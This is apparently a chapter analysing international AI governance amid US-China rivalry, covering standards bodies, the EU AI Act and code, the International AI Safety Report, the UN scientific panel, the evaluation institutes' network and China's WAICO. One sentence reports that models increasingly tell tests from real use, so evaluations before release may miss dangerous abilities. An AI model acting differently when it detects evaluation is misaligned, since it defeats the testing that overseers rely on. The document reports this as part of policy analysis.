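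The United States and China both do better with a common standard than with two, but each prefers its own. If they settle on the American standard, China's payoff would fall by 1 if it went back to its own, and the United States' payoff would fall by 5 if it switched to China's. Neither has a reason to leave, so nobody has to police the agreement.

Reaching a common standard is harder, because each side hopes the other will give way. If neither can predict the other's choice, in equilibrium each insists on its own standard with a probability of five in six. At that probability, insisting and conceding have the same expected payoff. The two sides end up with different standards 72 percent of the time, usually because both insist and occasionally because both concede. Each gets 2.5 on average, less than the 3 it would get if both used its rival's standard.

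Concern for relative gains makes conceding less attractive. If each side counts a share $w$ of its rival's payoff as its own loss, it concedes to a rival that insists only if

$$3 - 5w > 2 - 2w$$

which requires $w$ to be below one third. At $w = 0.5$, conceding is worth 0.5 and separate standards are worth 1, so both sides insist.

Suppose a third party writes a standard that neither rival regards as the other's, and that is worth 4 to each if both adopt it. At $w = 0.5$ its value to each falls to 2, which is still twice that of separate standards. A third party that both rivals accept as neutral could therefore do some good with very little money. The rivals could also take turns, with American standards in some fields and Chinese ones in others, but at $w = 0.5$ each would be tempted to back out whenever its turn came to concede.

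These payoffs apply to standards for vocabulary and measurement. The channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed to create, for example, will work better if both sides mean the same thing by an incident. A requirement to test every model for three months before release has different payoffs, because it delays each launch and each side would gain if only the other obeyed. People call both "standards", but the second kind fits the race models and needs somebody to check compliance.

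### Committees with both rivals in the room

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), whose members are national standards bodies, set up a joint committee on AI in 2017. An American body runs its secretariat, China is a full member, and the committee first met in Beijing. Each country has one vote. A draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes oppose it, so neither great power can impose or veto a standard by itself.

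Companies and governments pay their own experts to take part in writing standards, while ISO and IEC get most of their income from membership dues and sales of the standards. Because users have to buy the text, an ISO standard is strictly speaking a club good, though its price is low.

The committee's best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in December 2023. It requires an organisation to assign responsibility for its AI systems, assess their risks and keep records. China has adopted it as a national standard, and American companies including Amazon Web Services and Anthropic have obtained certificates of compliance. But it sets no minimum level of safety for models, so a certificate shows that a company has a process for managing risk, not that its latest model is safe. ISO standards also often take about three years to write, which is too slow for tests of the most advanced models.

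Companies from rival countries can develop technical standards together, as China's Huawei and the American chip company Qualcomm did when both contributed to the worldwide 5G standard. After the United States restricted exports to Huawei in 2019, some American companies held back from standards meetings because sharing technical details there might have broken the law. In June 2020 the Commerce Department made an exception for standards work, partly out of concern that Huawei would write more of the standards if American companies were absent.

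China is also very active in the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for communications. The chair of the ITU's study group on security standards called China the group's largest partner, according to *European Experts Look to China for Stronger Cooperation on AI Governance* (2026), an article from a Chinese state outlet. American officials see such activity as a threat, and the administration's AI Action Plan directed the government to counter Chinese influence in international bodies, including the ITU. This may bring more American experts to the meetings, but they would be there as much to block Chinese proposals as to write good standards.

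### Rules written in Europe

The EU's AI Act gives some standards legal weight. If a "high-risk" system, such as software for screening job applicants, follows an approved European standard, it is presumed to meet the law's matching requirements. In May 2023 the European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and in October 2025 they adopted emergency measures meant to finish the main standards by the end of 2026.

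The delay has already pushed back the law's duties for high-risk systems, which were to apply from August 2026. The Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states settled on December 2027 for most of these systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The drafting was slow because hundreds of experts, many from companies with a stake in the result, had to agree on how to measure things like robustness and bias, and rivalry between the United States and China had little to do with it.

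A separate code of practice, drafted by outside experts for the Commission and published in July 2025, covers the most advanced general-purpose models. Developers who sign its safety chapter agree to publish a framework for managing severe risks, evaluate their models, let outsiders test them and report serious incidents. Signing is voluntary, but the underlying legal duties apply to anyone who offers such a model in Europe, and signing is the simplest way to show compliance.

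About two dozen companies had signed the European text by August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. The text had therefore become a common reference for most of the American industry, although the US government had not written it and did not much like it. No Chinese company had signed, so the text did not give the United States and China a shared standard.

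#### How far the rules travel

The legal scholar Anu Bradford called the spread of EU rules through the market the "Brussels effect". A company that wants European customers has to follow EU rules, and it will often follow them everywhere if maintaining two versions of a product costs more than maintaining one. If this works for AI, the EU could supply safety rules to people in countries that never passed any.

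EU rules that require testing affect what companies do elsewhere more easily than rules that delay releases. Suppose a company earns a fifth of its revenue in Europe. Once it has tested a model for dangerous abilities to satisfy the AI Office, it can use the results everywhere without further testing. But if the rule also delays the release by a month, the company can still release the model on time elsewhere and lose only a month of its European revenue. Meta has shown that companies can separate markets in this way, since its licences for the image-reading versions of several Llama models exclude companies based in the EU.

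The US government can also push back. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. Chinese developers that give away their models and earn little in Europe have less to lose from ignoring the code, although the law still covers models they offer there.

Rules can also spread by treaty. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with more members than the EU, has a convention on AI and human rights that is open to countries outside Europe. *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists Canada, Israel and Japan among the signatories and records the EU's ratification in May 2026. The United States signed under President Biden, but China has not signed. The convention leaves national security largely to each government,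 so it doesn't cover the part of AI development where the rivalry is most intense.

### The International AI Safety Report

Scientific assessments are closer to ordinary research. One good summary of what AI can do and how it might go wrong can serve every government, so a single willing supplier is enough. The United Kingdom has been the main supplier so far. Governments at its 2023 Bletchley Park summit commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February.

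The British government owns the copyright and lets anyone reuse the text. Nine of the 14 people in the secretariat work for AISI, and the other five for Mila, a research institute in Montreal. More than 100 experts took part. The independent writing team had full control over the content, and a panel of advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations commented on drafts.

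The second edition lists China among its nominators but not the United States, which had nominated an adviser for the first. The American absence did little to reduce the supply of knowledge. Researchers from Stanford, Harvard and MIT helped write the report, which American officials can read in full for free. Two professors from Tsinghua University in Beijing served as senior advisers, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the report.

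The absence of the United States matters more if the report is to serve as an agreed starting point for negotiations, because then, like a standard, it is more useful if both sides accept it. Even China's participation falls short of an endorsement, since the advisers gave only technical feedback and the text does not represent any government's views. The report also makes no policy recommendations, which probably makes it easier for governments to take part but also to ignore the report.

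The findings are useful to anyone who writes tests. Bengio and colleagues warn that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so evaluations before release may miss dangerous abilities. They also report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but that most risk management remains voluntary.

There is little evidence that governments acted on the International AI Safety Report. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), from the Office of the Chair, presented the report as a basis for discussion at India's 2026 AI summit. Discussion at a summit is weak evidence of use, since nobody can tell which decisions would have been different without the report.

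### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025, along with an annual Global Dialogue where governments discuss policy. In February 2026 it approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The panel nonetheless includes scientists from both the United States and China.

The UN's AI panel has to report every year. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, the UN's climate panel takes six to seven years over each assessment and its biodiversity counterpart takes three. Governments help to run those two bodies and approve their summaries line by line. The governments that negotiated the AI panel could not agree on such a role. Developing countries wanted some link to governments, richer countries opposed it, and the resolution left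 the panel's working methods vague. The AI panel is faster and more independent as a result, but governments may feel less bound by a text they did not help to write.

The 40 members are also not fully independent of industry, since four of them work mainly for large American technology companies. Governments limited the UN's agencies to administrative support because the agencies compete with one another for shrinking donor money. The arrangement depends on staff from several agencies, so its full cost is hard to isolate.

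The panel's preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026, five days before the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. According to WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026), the report found more than 40 frameworks and sets of ethical guidelines for AI around the world. That number is strong evidence that the world is not short of written principles, but the report found the frameworks and guidelines fragmented, inconsistent and rarely tested to see whether they worked.

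dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks* reports that the panel also put the American share of the computing power in the top 500 AI supercomputers at 75 percent and the Chinese share at 15 percent. The panel therefore depends on companies in two countries for much of the information it needs. It can summarise what those companies and outside researchers publish, but it has no power to demand access to the companies' models. Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* describes the panel's role as scientific rather than regulatory and says a fuller report is expected in 2027.

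McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, disputes that the panel's role can be purely scientific. He argues that deciding what counts as a risk or an opportunity is a political choice, and that the UN has consistently treated the spread of AI as necessary for development. The objection has some force, because an assessment that must interest 193 governments will give considerable space to access and development, leaving less for how a laboratory might lose control of its systems.

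Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the UN panel and chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, so the two assessments could easily have repeated each other. The report's second edition dropped bias, privacy and copyright to focus on emerging risks from the most advanced systems, partly so that it would complement the UN's work. Some overlap remains, but two assessments do not harm each other the way two incompatible standards would. If they agree, a government that distrusts one has the other as a reason to believe the finding.

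An annual report may still be too slow. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably finish some tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour. By July, the UN panel expected that agents would soon complete tasks lasting days or weeks. The two statements measure different things, but a minister who relied on the February figure through the autumn would have badly underestimated the models then on sale.

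### The network of institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), a group of government testing bodies, began work in San Francisco in November 2024 with members from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not a member. According to the network's founding statement, the institutes' purpose was to advance AI safety and help governments understand the risks.

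A year later, after a meeting in San Diego, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the change as a new focus that reflects long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, and describes Britain as the network's coordinator. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names, and removing it from the network's name probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in the network.

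The change narrowed the network's stated purpose, but it may have moved the work towards something its members can do well. Agreed ways of measuring AI systems are self-enforcing standards, and members can adopt them without slowing their companies down. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* set out where the institutes agreed before India's summit. The network has also published a document on best practice and met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue that work, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. The members have run joint tests of AI models, so they use at least some of what they produce.

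Each government pays for its own institute, so the small American budget limits what the network can draw on. The published guidance is a public good that a laboratory in Beijing can download, while joint tests and private discussions are a club good for the ten members. Some secrecy would remain even if China joined. The American institute recently helped develop 600 questions on chemistry that can be used for good or harm, and FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the developers are keeping the questions private. Rivals could share the method behind such a test long before they shared the questions.

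### China's organisation and the American response

China has built its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) lists Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos among them, and The Business Times' *Waico* notes that no G7 or EU country was an original signatory. WAICO had 38 members by mid-August, according to Stanciuc's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026).

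When China first proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a foreign ministry official said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, written by a European standards office in China, reports that the founding agreement instead prioritises training and joint research for developing countries, matching suppliers of AI with users, and supporting the UN. Safety is among the agreement's general aims but is not one of these three priorities.

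This looks more like the contest for influence seen in the aid statistics than a programme of safety research. It could still do some good, since a country with trained specialists is better able to test the AI systems it buys. SESEC leaves open whether members will have real influence or will simply adopt standards led by China. If they simply adopt them, WAICO could produce the bad outcome in the payoff table. By a Chinese estimate, the members cover nearly half of the world's land and population, which is enough to sustain a separate standard.

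Washington's main AI coalition is Pax Silica, which it launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and other AI inputs. In August 2026 the State Department was preparing a letter to 35 partner governments, according to Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026). Mint's *US vs China AI race* quotes the draft: "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." The draft did not name China, but it ruled out combining Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones.

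The two bodies duplicate each other less than the letter implies. AI Central's *Tug-of-War* notes that Pax Silica deals with the physical supply chain and WAICO with governance and training, so a country could join both without contradiction. Only Kazakhstan had done so. If the 24 members of one body and 38 of the other had been drawn at random from the world's roughly 195 countries, about five would be in both. American pressure does not explain the whole gap between five and one, because most countries had chosen a side before the draft existed. Japan, for example, would have stayed out of the Shanghai-based WAICO even without the letter.

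WAICO's membership rose by nine to 38 in its first month and was still 38 in November. American pressure could explain why it stopped growing, but so could a lack of other countries that wanted to join. Members still held a first summit in Beijing, where Iran proposed a department for AI ethics, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Russia's acceptance of the agreement took effect on 26 November, according to Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*.

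China's ambassador in Washington has also invited the United States to join Waico, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. A news site reported in October that Beijing had offered the EU a place. According to Interfax's *В ЕК опровергли получение приглашения КНР вступить во Всемирную организацию по ИИ*, the European Commission denied receiving a formal invitation and said it already worked on AI risks through the UN, the G7, the G20 and the OECD, and had recently joined Pax Silica.

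Rivalry has so far added an institution and divided the membership, but it has not stopped either side from building institutions. It is harder to tell whether rivalry has blocked anything useful, because the most likely loss is a joint body that nobody proposed. The clearest sign of a loss is that the American government withheld support from the UN panel and the *International AI Safety Report*, even though neither belongs to China.

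### Knowledge, rules and compliance

Few of these bodies have a budget that can be compared directly with the \$10 million budget of America's CAISI, because governments and employers pay most of the people involved. The table therefore lists funding sources instead of budgets.

| Body | Who bears the cost | Part played by the two rivals | Main output | Sign of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC committee | Dues, sales and experts' employers | Both are full members | Management and vocabulary standards | National adoption in China, certificates in the US |
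| European standards bodies | EU, members and experts' employers | Neither is a member | Standards for high-risk systems | Little until the legal duties apply |
| EU code of practice | EU and outside experts | American companies signed, Chinese ones had not by August 2025 | Duties for advanced models | Developers report to the AI Office |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Mainly the UK, with Mila | China nominated an adviser, the US did not | Yearly assessment | Discussion at summits |
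| UN panel | UN agencies and donors | Scientists from both, US government opposed | Preliminary assessment | Opening evidence for the Geneva dialogue |
| Network of institutes | Each member government | US only | Guidance on evaluation | Joint tests |
| WAICO | China as host, other funding unclear | China only | Founding agreement and first summit | None yet on safety |

Third parties are best at supplying knowledge. A British secretariat and a hundred experts can produce an assessment that everyone can read, and it loses little content if one great power refuses to back it. Such assessments are limited by the speed of AI progress and by what companies choose to disclose. More money would help assessors keep up with AI progress but would not do much to increase disclosure.

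There are many rules for AI, but few are both precise and shared. The United States and China share management standards at ISO, but the EU's code has so far brought in mainly American and European companies. The most promising work for a third party is on definitions and methods of measurement, because both countries would gain from agreeing on them and neither would have to slow its AI development. Singapore or an ISO committee is better placed to do this than the EU, whose rules carry legal duties, or a body founded by either country.

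These bodies are by far weakest at securing compliance. ISO auditors check a company's procedures, the UN panel can't inspect anything, and the network has no authority over developers. The EU's AI Office can demand documents and impose fines, but its power depends on a company wanting to offer a model in Europe. Its requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after the summer's hacking incidents show that companies that sign the code still face scrutiny.

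Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Dario Amodei's proposals for slowing AI development include a global standards body as one possible form of cooperation with China. Amodei says any such agreement would need either strong verification or limits modest enough that cheating would not bring a decisive military advantage. A standard that only set a common vocabulary would easily be modest enough, but a rule that held back the most capable models would need strong verification, which would require both powers to let inspectors into their data centres.
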